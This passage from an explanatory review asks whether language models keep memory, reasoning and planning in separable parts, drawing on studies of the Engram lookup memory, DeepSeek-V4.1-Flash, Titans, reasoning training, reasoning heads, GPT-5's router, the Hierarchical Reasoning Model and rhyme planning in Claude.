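The edit damaged arithmetic even more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Its score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark barely changed. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or calculates them with narrowly used directions. Either way, the result separates arithmetic from other skills in the "formal reasoning" domain of Han and colleagues, in which arithmetic, logic and code shared neurons. Both findings could be true, since tasks can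 share neurons and still depend on different directions in the weights.

The edit also impaired recall of some facts more than others. Accuracy on the rarest kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78 per cent, while accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. The edit therefore seems to separate widely used mechanisms from narrowly used ones, and both groups include facts and skills.

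The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 20 per cent on ordinary text. The dissociation is probably one-way, because the high-curvature directions serve many kinds of input and deleting them would likely damage recall along with logic. Merullo and colleagues have found something a model can reason without, but they have not found a reasoning module.

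### How Engram works

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, took the second approach. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, they added a large lookup table called Engram to a mixture-of-experts model. Much of any text consists of fixed names and phrases. An ordinary model has to identify what these refer to over several layers, but a table could supply that information in one step. In an example they reproduce, a model's hidden state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country in the first three layers, a title in the next two, and Diana only in the sixth.

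Suppose the model has just read "Alexander the Great". Engram first gives the same number to tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent. It then takes the last two tokens and the last three, which here are "the great" and "alexander the great".

There are about a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, to turn each sequence into a row number in a smaller table. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row number. To limit the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, because two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. Each row holds an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Engram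 joins the 16 embeddings it finds into one vector, *e*ₜ.

The same phrase can mean different things, and collisions bring in noise, so Engram compares the vector with the current hidden state *h*ₜ. The result is a gate between 0 and 1:

αₜ = σ( RMSNorm(*h*ₜ) · RMSNorm(*W*ₖ*e*ₜ) / √*d* )

The learned matrix *W*ₖ turns the retrieved vector into a key, and RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length. *d* is the number of entries in the hidden state, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A second matrix, *W*ᵥ, turns *e*ₜ into the content to add, and Engram multiplies that content by αₜ. A short convolution then mixes in results from nearby earlier tokens, and the layer adds the output to the residual stream before its attention heads run.

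Ignoring learned scaling, the input to σ is √*d* times the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the key. In the 27-billion-parameter version, *d* is 2,560, so even slight agreement or disagreement with the context is enough to nearly open or close the gate. A cosine of 0.05 gives a gate value of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07.

The lookup comes closer to Fodor's idea of encapsulation than any group of neurons in the earlier sections. Its only input is two or three token numbers, so nothing else in the context affects which rows it returns. The gate, by contrast, depends on the whole hidden state. Because the lookup needs only those tokens, a computer can work out in advance which rows to fetch and keep the table in ordinary memory instead of scarce GPU memory. Doing this with a table of 100 billion parameters slowed two small models by at most 2.8 per cent.

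### Dividing the budget between experts and memory

A table row costs almost nothing to keep when the model isn't using it, and the same is true of an expert. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide these inactive parameters between the two. If ρ is the share that goes to experts, then:

memory parameters = (1 − ρ) × (total parameters − parameters active per token)

The researchers trained models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, varying the share of inactive parameters given to memory while holding the total size and the computation per token constant. The loss was lowest when memory had 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters, and it rose with a larger or smaller share. With about 60 per cent in memory, the models did roughly as well as those with no memory.

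The curve suggests that tables and experts do somewhat different jobs, since otherwise the split of the budget wouldn't matter, but it doesn't show what those jobs are. The benefit was modest. At 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. All these models had about ten times as many total parameters as they used per token, so the best split might differ at other ratios.

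### Why reasoning gained more than rare facts

For a larger test, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token. One had 72 routed experts in each layer, and the other had 55 and a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
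|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about mostly obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| CCPM | Matching classical Chinese verse to paraphrases | 79.6 | 87.1 | 7.5 |
| BBH | A mixture of tasks chosen for difficulty | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| DROP | Questions that require reasoning about a passage | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
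| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's abstract puts the MMLU gain at 3.4, which these scores don't support.)

Oddly, a table of stored phrases adds 5.0 points on BBH, which is mostly a reasoning benchmark, but just 0.2 on PopQA, which tests only recall. Some of the differences may be noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 3 points is about five problems. But BBH has thousands of questions, so a 5.0-point gain is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen.

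The PopQA result is easier to explain. Experts also store facts, and this model has 17 fewer experts in each layer to make room for the table, so its total capacity for facts may hardly have changed. A third model kept the 55 experts and had a memory of 18.5 billion parameters. It scored 57.5 on BBH and 21.2 on PopQA, a further gain of 1.8 points, so adding memory without removing anything helped slightly with rare facts.

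Cheng and colleagues propose that Engram improves reasoning by increasing the model's "effective depth". If the table identifies Diana at once, the early layers don't have to, which leaves more layers for harder work. To test this, the researchers turned the hidden state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the model's final prediction. With Engram, the early layers' predictions were much closer to the final one. They also compared hidden states between models with and without Engram. Those at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

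Neither test measures reasoning. A table indexed by the last few words is well suited to predicting the next word, which would bring early predictions closer to the final one even if the later layers did nothing new. The second test used hidden states at the last token of named entities, where a table of names should help most. It supports the claim that the model recognises "Diana, Princess of Wales" sooner, but it doesn't show whether the model then uses the spare layers to reason.

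Tests on long documents provide better evidence. Cheng and colleagues took an Engram model from the point in training when its loss equalled that of the finished comparison model, then gave both the same further training on long texts. When asked for several items hidden in a long text, the Engram model found 97.0 per cent and the comparison model 84.2 per cent. The answers were in the text, so the table couldn't have stored them. The backbone must have been doing something better, perhaps because its attention heads attended less to neighbouring words. This supports the general idea that the table frees the backbone from some of its work, though the evidence concerns attention more than depth.

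Researchers could test the explanation directly with problems that have an adjustable number of steps. If Engram frees several layers, its advantage should grow with the number of steps a model must complete before it answers. Researchers could also add layers to the model without Engram and check whether it improves on the same benchmarks. Alternatively, knowledge of words and phrases may directly improve BBH scores, since some of the tasks concern sarcasm, films and sport.

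### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues also blocked only Engram's output in a trained model. The model kept just 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual benchmarks, with the lowest figure for TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. Merullo and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary weights. In both cases, the model lost facts from memory but could still use facts in the text it was given.

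The main flaw is that the model had never trained without the table, so some of the damage may come from disruption rather than lost facts, as with other ablations. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, so they report only the two extremes. That leaves out the most interesting cases, BBH and mathematics, where scores would have shown whether the reasoning gains depend on the table when the model answers or on a backbone that had developed differently.

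The comparison model, which never had a table, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA. If the shut-off test used the 27-billion-parameter Engram model, that model's score fell to about 15. A model trained without a table stores most of the same facts in its experts. The shut-off test therefore shows where the Engram model keeps its facts, but is weak evidence of how many it would know if it had never had a table. To separate lost facts from the disruption of shutting off the table, researchers could train the model a little further with the table off, on text that doesn't contain the facts in question, and measure how much of its performance returns.

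### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released a much larger model with this kind of memory in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its backbone and 196 billion in Engram. The memory is split evenly between the second and fifteenth of the model's 40 layers and covers sequences of two, three and four tokens. It has 48 tables of about 16 million rows each, and for each token the model reads 48 of the roughly 768 million rows. DeepSeek left out the short convolution because the improvement from it didn't justify the extra complexity.

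The backbone is also divided into an encoder, which is the first 20 layers, and a decoder, which is the last 20. In both halves, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, as in an ordinary language model. But for information from far back in the text, the decoder layers rely on the encoder's final output instead of each computing their own version of it. The model can therefore skip the decoder for almost all of a long prompt. It uses about 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

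As with experts, the division saves computation, but that is not evidence that it also separates abilities. Every token the model writes passes through both halves.

The model's benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of the memory either, so they don't prove that a large table adds facts but not reasoning, which would be the reverse of the 27-billion-parameter result. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces DeepSeek's model card, which compares the model before fine-tuning with the earlier V4-Flash. The score rose from 30.1 to 42.3 on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, and fell from 86.9 to 86.1 on BBH, a test of reasoning.

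But the two models differ in far more than the table. The new backbone has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice the old one's 284 billion. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens, compared with the more than 32 trillion DeepSeek reports for V4. It also handles images and uses a different attention system and a different method of updating weights. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) credits the benchmark results to new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning. Measuring the memory's contribution would require training the same backbone on the same data with and without the memory, as Cheng and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

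### What the tables hold

Because the weights are public, outsiders can at least test what the finished model uses its tables for. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, wanted to compress the tables, and began by setting every row to zero. They did the same to a similar memory in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept:

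| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (mostly obscure subjects) | 30% | 67% |
| NQ-open (questions typed into a search engine) | 71% | 84% |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 83% | 87% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 91% | 95% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA and 14.4 on TriviaQA. Its answers were still well formed, but they named the wrong people and places. The TriviaQA loss was much smaller than the one Cheng and colleagues reported for a 27-billion-parameter model, which kept only 29 per cent of its score. A likely reason is that the newer model has a backbone about 26 times as large and trained on about 170 times as much text, so well-known facts appeared often enough for it to store them outside the table as well. The table's relative size doesn't explain the difference, because Engram makes up 26 per cent of the newer model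 and 21 per cent of the older one. The 29 per cent figure shouldn't be carried over to other models with a lookup memory.

The gates were also higher on rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate in DeepSeek's model was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 questions, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each two-token lookup in the first module contributed to the residual stream. Rows for very common sequences accounted for 32 per cent of the lookups but under 4 per cent of the contribution. A row's effect also depended on context. Measured by the squared gate, the effect of the second module's row for "a good" was dozens of times as strong in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

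Chen and colleagues then stored each number in the tables with about one bit instead of eight. Accuracy on PopQA fell by 6.2 points for the quarter of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers and by 1.5 for the quarter with the most. When they used the coarse numbers only to compute the gates, accuracy didn't fall. When they used them only for the content that the gates let through, it fell as much as when they used them for both. So these answers depend on the precise content of the rows, but a rough version is enough to determine when to use it.

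The rows may contain the facts, or a row may only identify the book and the backbone may then supply the author. Similarly, patching an activation for "Eiffel Tower" may pass on a name and not a city. Zeroing the row would ruin the answer in either case. One way to tell the difference would be to alter a row until the model gives a new author, then ask it when the book came out and what it is about. If the row only identifies the book, those answers should change too. Cheng and colleagues' account of effective depth, in which Engram recognises names early, fits the idea that rows only identify books at least as well as the idea that they contain the facts.

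Chen and colleagues tested only knowledge. They didn't retrain the model after zeroing its tables, so their experiment has the same flaw as the earlier shut-off test. There is less evidence about reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Bi and colleagues, which found that this kind of memory helped with some scientific reasoning problems and hurt with others. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* describes a training run on mathematics problems in which the average reward rose from 0.51 to 0.78 in about 80 steps, even though the tables were frozen. The backbone can evidently get better at mathematics while the memory stays the same, which is a useful kind of separability. However, LMSYS gives no comparison with a run that updated the tables.

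Building a memory into a model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Vollmer (2026), an independent developer, describes two such models in *Think Twice*. The larger had a backbone of 10.2 billion parameters and a memory of 1.8 billion. By the end of pre-training, the gate at each point where the memory fed into the models averaged at most 0.0031. Deleting the memory changed the loss by less than 0.002 in both models, so Vollmer released them without it.

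Vollmer suggests that the layers before the memory were already combining neighbouring words, and that collisions made the lookups noisy. The gate's formula may be another reason. Engram compares the hidden state with the retrieved rows, but Vollmer's gate depends on the hidden state alone. It can't separate useful rows from collisions, so training may have closed it everywhere because that was safest. A software fault also caused parts of the models to train with a different optimiser from the one Vollmer had chosen. These results come from one developer's project and don't show that lookup memories fail in general.

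### Memory that changes while the model runs

Engram's rows don't change after training, so the table can't record anything from a conversation. An agent's harness can save notes in files, but those stay outside the network. *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, Google, 2024) proposed a memory inside the network that learns while the model processes input.

The memory in Titans is a small neural network, *M*, next to an attention mechanism that handles recent text. For each token, the model computes a key *k*ₜ and a value *v*ₜ, and the memory should return the value when it receives the key. Its error is ℓ(*M*) = ‖*M*(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖². The gradient of this error serves as a measure of surprise, and the memory's weights change in proportion to it:

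*S*ₜ = ηₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ = (1 − φₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

θₜ sets how much the current token changes the memory, ηₜ sets how much surprise carries over from earlier tokens, and φₜ is the rate of forgetting. The model computes all three from the input. To recall something, it passes a query through *M* without changing *M*'s weights.

Suppose a memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should return 1 for a certain key. With θ at 0.25 and no forgetting or carry-over, the gradient is −2, so the number moves to 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is only −1, and the number moves to 0.75. The gradient, which serves as the measure of surprise, is smaller the second time because the memory already partly stores the pair, so the update is smaller too.

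*Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) extends this approach with a model called Hope. Hope combines a version of Titans that also learns how to modify itself with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. Blocks that update after a short stretch of text can pick up details of the current document, and those that update only after a much longer stretch keep what holds across many documents.

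Titans also differs from a fixed table in how it stores and finds information. Engram looks up a row by the exact words, so changing one row affects only the sequences that lead to it. Titans retrieves by learned similarity and keeps everything in the same weights, so new material can overwrite old. Hope separates memory from reasoning less clearly than a table does, because it treats ordinary feed-forward blocks as memories that change slowly. Its parts differ in how quickly they change, which is closer to Simon's rooms and cubicles than to a store with a separate reader. A memory that changes as the model reads is also harder to test. Researchers can zero Engram's rows once and run any benchmark, but the effect of ablating Titans's memory depends on what the model has just read, so each test must also fix the preceding text.

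## Checking whether deliberate reasoning has a component of its own

Many chatbots have a setting that makes the model "think" by writing out intermediate steps, sometimes running to thousands of tokens, before it answers. This setting doesn't show that the model has a separate reasoning component, because it could work in three ways. One set of weights may do everything, with the model writing more when thinking is on. The model may have internal parts that work mainly when it reasons. Or the product may send the request to a different model. Users can't tell which is true by trying the setting, because all three would produce slower and usually better answers.

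### What a thinking setting controls

*HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for such settings, defines a thinking mode as a control on how many tokens a model may use for intermediate steps. DeepSeek (2026) lists three modes for its V4 models, from "Non-think" to "Think Max", but no separate reasoning component among the architecture's parts.

The modes also overlap. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with both modes, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. It wrote 16,466 tokens per answer with thinking on and still 12,506 with thinking off.

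They then separated the two modes by replacing each feed-forward block with two copies, one trained on long reasoning and the other on direct answers, with the attention heads shared. Direct answers took 4,101 tokens, compared with 8,665 in an ordinary model trained on the same data, and their accuracy was 45 per cent rather than 35. Accuracy with thinking on was about 60 per cent in both models. The two modes had apparently been interfering with each other in the shared weights, although the extra parameters in the second copy may also have helped.

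This doesn't make the "thinking" copy a reasoning module. The other copy still solved nearly half of these problems, with about 4,000 tokens of working, so it must reason too. Like the small network that learned addition twice, the model may have two sets of weights that do much the same job.

Prompting can close some of the gap between non-thinking and thinking modes without training. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (*NeuReasoner*, 2026) had Qwen3 models with thinking off call themselves repeatedly, with instructions such as to split up the question or check an answer. The larger models matched or beat their own thinking mode on mathematics, code and probability judgements. They fell short on tasks involving risk or uncertainty, such as deciding whether to keep inflating a balloon that may burst. The prompted models also had tools for mathematics and code, so those comparisons reveal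 little about the weights.

### What reasoning training adds

Developers make reasoning models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeed. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. If either method adds a reasoning component, the base model, which has had neither kind of training, should lack it.

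Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on sentences from a reasoning model's solutions and used it to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they learned a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its hidden state. Then they ran both models on the same problem, with the base model writing the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

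They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On a set of 500 competition problems, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 per cent, its RL-trained version 95.8 and the hybrid 81.8. Recovery was therefore 20.7/34.7, or 60 per cent. The averages over three mathematics benchmarks depended heavily on the type of training:

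| Training | Model pairs | Average recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 4 | 76% | 5–12% |
| Distillation | 4 | 8% | 12–24% |
| Distillation, then RL | 1 | 20% | 22–29% |

(The paper gives 11 per cent for distillation, which matches its scores only if the mixed model counts as distilled.)

The learned vectors matter. In two RL-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on two of the benchmarks. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

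Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. The conclusion about RL may give the base model too much credit. The timing came from the complete reasoning model, which processed the whole solution so far at every token. To go back at the right moment, a model has to detect a mistake, which may be the hardest part of the reasoning. The conclusion about distillation rests on the hybrid's failure, but the researchers acknowledge that the hybrid could also have failed because their method finds poor vectors for distilled models. They didn't find a separate component for reasoning in either case. Their vectors are directions in the residual stream, which all parts of the model share, and they didn't trace the timing to particular neurons or heads.

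Other studies show how small the changes from RL can be. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained only 13 numbers. Each weight matrix *W* changed according to:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the existing matrix, the *P* matrices are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the *v* values. The update can therefore only recombine directions that the matrix already uses. Training just 13 of these values with RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised training of the same 13 values reached 83 per cent.

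Weight matrices throughout the model share those 13 numbers, so changing one number alters the computation in many places. We therefore can't tell from the update's small size whether reasoning happens in one part of the model. Morris and colleagues also note that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems, which would leave less for the models to learn during RL.

Some of the improvement is in formatting rather than reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RL. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all the checkpoints together so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. About ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and the ones that strengthened mainly marked formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of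 formulas. Adding those strengthened features to the base model raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5 per cent.

That score counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. When the graders ignored format, the features made little difference, so early training had mostly taught the model to format answers it could already find. After a further 2,000 steps of training, accuracy with format ignored rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so the model had become better at solving problems.

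Researchers still disagree about how such improvements arise. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes them to a reranking of tokens that the base model already favours, at the few points where it is uncertain. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that RL both selects among a model's strategies and improves them, and that harder training problems help it improve them. Most of this evidence comes from small open models and short training runs on mathematics. The leading companies train far larger models for much longer, so RL may add more to those models.

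### Reasoning heads and reasoning features

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits in models before and after reasoning training, and called an attention head "emergent" if it appeared only in the later circuit. Distillation and other supervised training added many heads to the circuits, and most of them stayed. RL on a Qwen model added only a few at a time, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

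To check what the heads do, they set 5 to 10 of them to zero in two distilled models. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the base model's circuit and to heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024 and AMC, an easier competition:

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
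| Emergent "reasoning" heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Base model's heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results don't support the existence of a reasoning module. The smaller model solved one fewer AIME problem out of 30 without its reasoning heads, while removing its trivia heads destroyed its performance. The larger model solved four more AIME problems without its reasoning heads. In a different model, ablating about ten heads that had emerged in supervised training drove scores close to zero, but removing the trivia heads also caused a collapse in the smaller model, so such a collapse need not be specific to reasoning.

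The way the researchers found the heads may partly explain this result. They contrasted typical openings from a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings from the base model, such as "To determine the". Heads that stand out in this contrast may only help produce the reasoning model's chattier style.

Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. They found that the circuits for the two modes largely overlapped and that no heads worked only with thinking on. The model used many additional heads with thinking off. If thinking had its own set of heads, the additional heads should have appeared with thinking on.

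Searches for learned features have the same problem with style. Researchers often label a feature "reasoning" if it is much more active on worked solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning, 45 to 90 per cent of the features activated, depending on the combination. For the rest, they had a language model write text without reasoning that still activated the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature did not activate. None of the features they examined passed both kinds of test.

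They also offer a mathematical explanation. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each feature it uses. A word such as "wait" recurs in much the same form, so one feature can capture it with little penalty. Reasoning varies from problem to problem and would need many features, each contributing little, so the penalty tends to remove them. The failure to find a reasoning feature may therefore be due to a limitation of the tool, and it doesn't rule out a mechanism spread over many features.

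The best candidate for a separate component covers only arithmetic, which is one part of deliberate reasoning. Du and colleagues found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially reduced accuracy on mathematics, while removing matched formatting features or random ones had little effect. This fits the earlier finding that arithmetic and language depend on different neurons.

### Sending the request to another model

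When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a fast model answered most questions, a separate reasoning model handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*. The router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included measured correctness and when users switched models.

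OpenAI designed this modularity at the level of the product and could replace either model without changing the other. But each was a complete language model with its own knowledge and some ability to reason, so they differed mainly in how much reasoning they did. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that this design also made the name "GPT-5" ambiguous. Outsiders may not know when a router is present. William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that GPT-4 might have used one too.

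OpenAI soon scaled back automatic routing. Within days of the launch, it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users of the free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* links the change to users' expectation that faster is better.

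OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) show that by August 2026, people on those plans could manually select "Think" for harder questions. By September, ChatGPT's voice feature used the same controls for model and reasoning effort as text chat. Other plans may still have some automatic switching. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the newest pair of models, a frontier model and a cheaper one for everyday work. OpenAI compares the two at maximum effort, so the choice of model is separate from the choice of effort.

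In 2025 OpenAI planned to merge GPT-5's fast and reasoning abilities into one model. An effort setting on Astra suggests that the company has done so, but doesn't prove that the same weights handle every effort level. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as a single model with both fast and reasoning modes. DeepSeek publishes V4's weights, so anyone can check what runs in each mode.

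### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Even when developers build a reasoning component into a network, it may not produce the results they credit to it. In June 2025, the start-up Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has two modules that run at different speeds, an idea taken from the brain. The slow module was supposed to plan and the fast one to work out details. With only 27 million parameters, HRM scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

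HRM does not write out its reasoning. The fast module updates its hidden state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed:

*z*(fast) ← *F*(*z*(fast), *z*(slow), puzzle)

The slow module then updates once:

*z*(slow) ← *S*(*z*(slow), *z*(fast))

After a few such cycles the model produces an answer. An outer loop feeds the final states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times, and training corrects the answer after each attempt.

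The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025. HRM scored 32 per cent on puzzles that its developers hadn't seen. The foundation then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop, which the original paper had hardly discussed, mattered much more than the modules, since a single round of refinement added 13 points.

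Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design further in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and uses one two-layer network for both kinds of update. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87 per cent on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, where HRM had scored 55. When she went back to two separate networks, the Sudoku score fell to about 82 per cent. She also removed a shortcut that had limited how far back through the loops training could adjust the computation, and this made a much larger difference than merging the networks.

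She kept the outer loop and the two hidden states, but reinterpreted one state as the current answer and the other as working notes. Merging the states lowered the Sudoku score to about 72 per cent. Storing the two kinds of information separately was useful, but a single network could process both, so the planner and its assistant were unnecessary.

Disabling the slow module in the finished HRM might not have revealed this because HRM, like the Engram models, had never trained without the part being disabled. The ARC Prize test was more informative because it replaced the modules with a plain component of equal size and retrained the model. An evaluator should ask for the same test of any component labeled "planner" or "reasoner" in a diagram.

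### Reasoning in hidden states

HRM is one of a growing number of models that reason by repeatedly updating hidden states. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes a recent one, BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway presented in August 2026. The model reasons in loops, each starting from the output of the previous one, and can use more loops for harder problems. It has 150 million parameters and scored almost 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Pathway plans a version with 600 billion parameters and a full language model based on the same design.

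Several of the methods above would not work on models that reason in loops, because these models write no text until the answer appears. Venhoff and colleagues began with written sentences, Ma and colleagues inserted and paraphrased words, and Wang and colleagues counted tokens such as "wait". Written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, but it gives researchers steps to test.

Repeated loops also make it harder to locate a component. If every loop uses the same weights, the same neurons may produce a candidate answer in the third loop and check it in the tenth. Ablating them in every loop would disable both functions and make them look inseparable. Researchers would have to ablate the neurons in one loop at a time and compare the errors.

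Loops have one advantage for this work, because each ends with a state of fixed size. Researchers could copy that state from one puzzle's run into another's, which is activation patching applied to a whole step of reasoning. They could also turn the state after each loop into a provisional answer, much as Cheng and colleagues did after each layer of their Engram models. On a grid puzzle, this would show which squares changed and when, but finding out why would still require intervening on the state.

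## Checking whether goals and planning sit in a separate part

Agency here means representing a goal, choosing actions towards it and revising those actions after feedback. Soar does this without a planning module. If a language model did keep its agency in a separate part, researchers should be able to change the goal there without changing the model's knowledge and skills. Disabling that part should leave a model that can explain how to reach a goal but doesn't pursue one.

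Changing a model's goal with a prompt doesn't show that goals have their own part, because a prompt can influence the whole network. For example, a model asked to argue for a policy and then against it has the same information about the policy both times. Swapping the goal is good evidence only if it is done by changing one place inside the model while the prompt stays the same.

### Planning a rhyme

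In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, in one of the few detailed studies of a closed model's internals. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that the model considered rhymes in advance rather than improvising until the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the new lines ended with the injected word. One poem about books continued "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

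This is a small goal swap, since the target changed without affecting the model's command of English. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The "green" feature also activates when the model reads the word in ordinary text, so the model doesn't seem to keep its plans in a separate store.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five models whose features they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time.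 Making the features for the planned word five times stronger corrected many of the errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The result for couplets was weaker. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they then wrote before the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning but little backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it.

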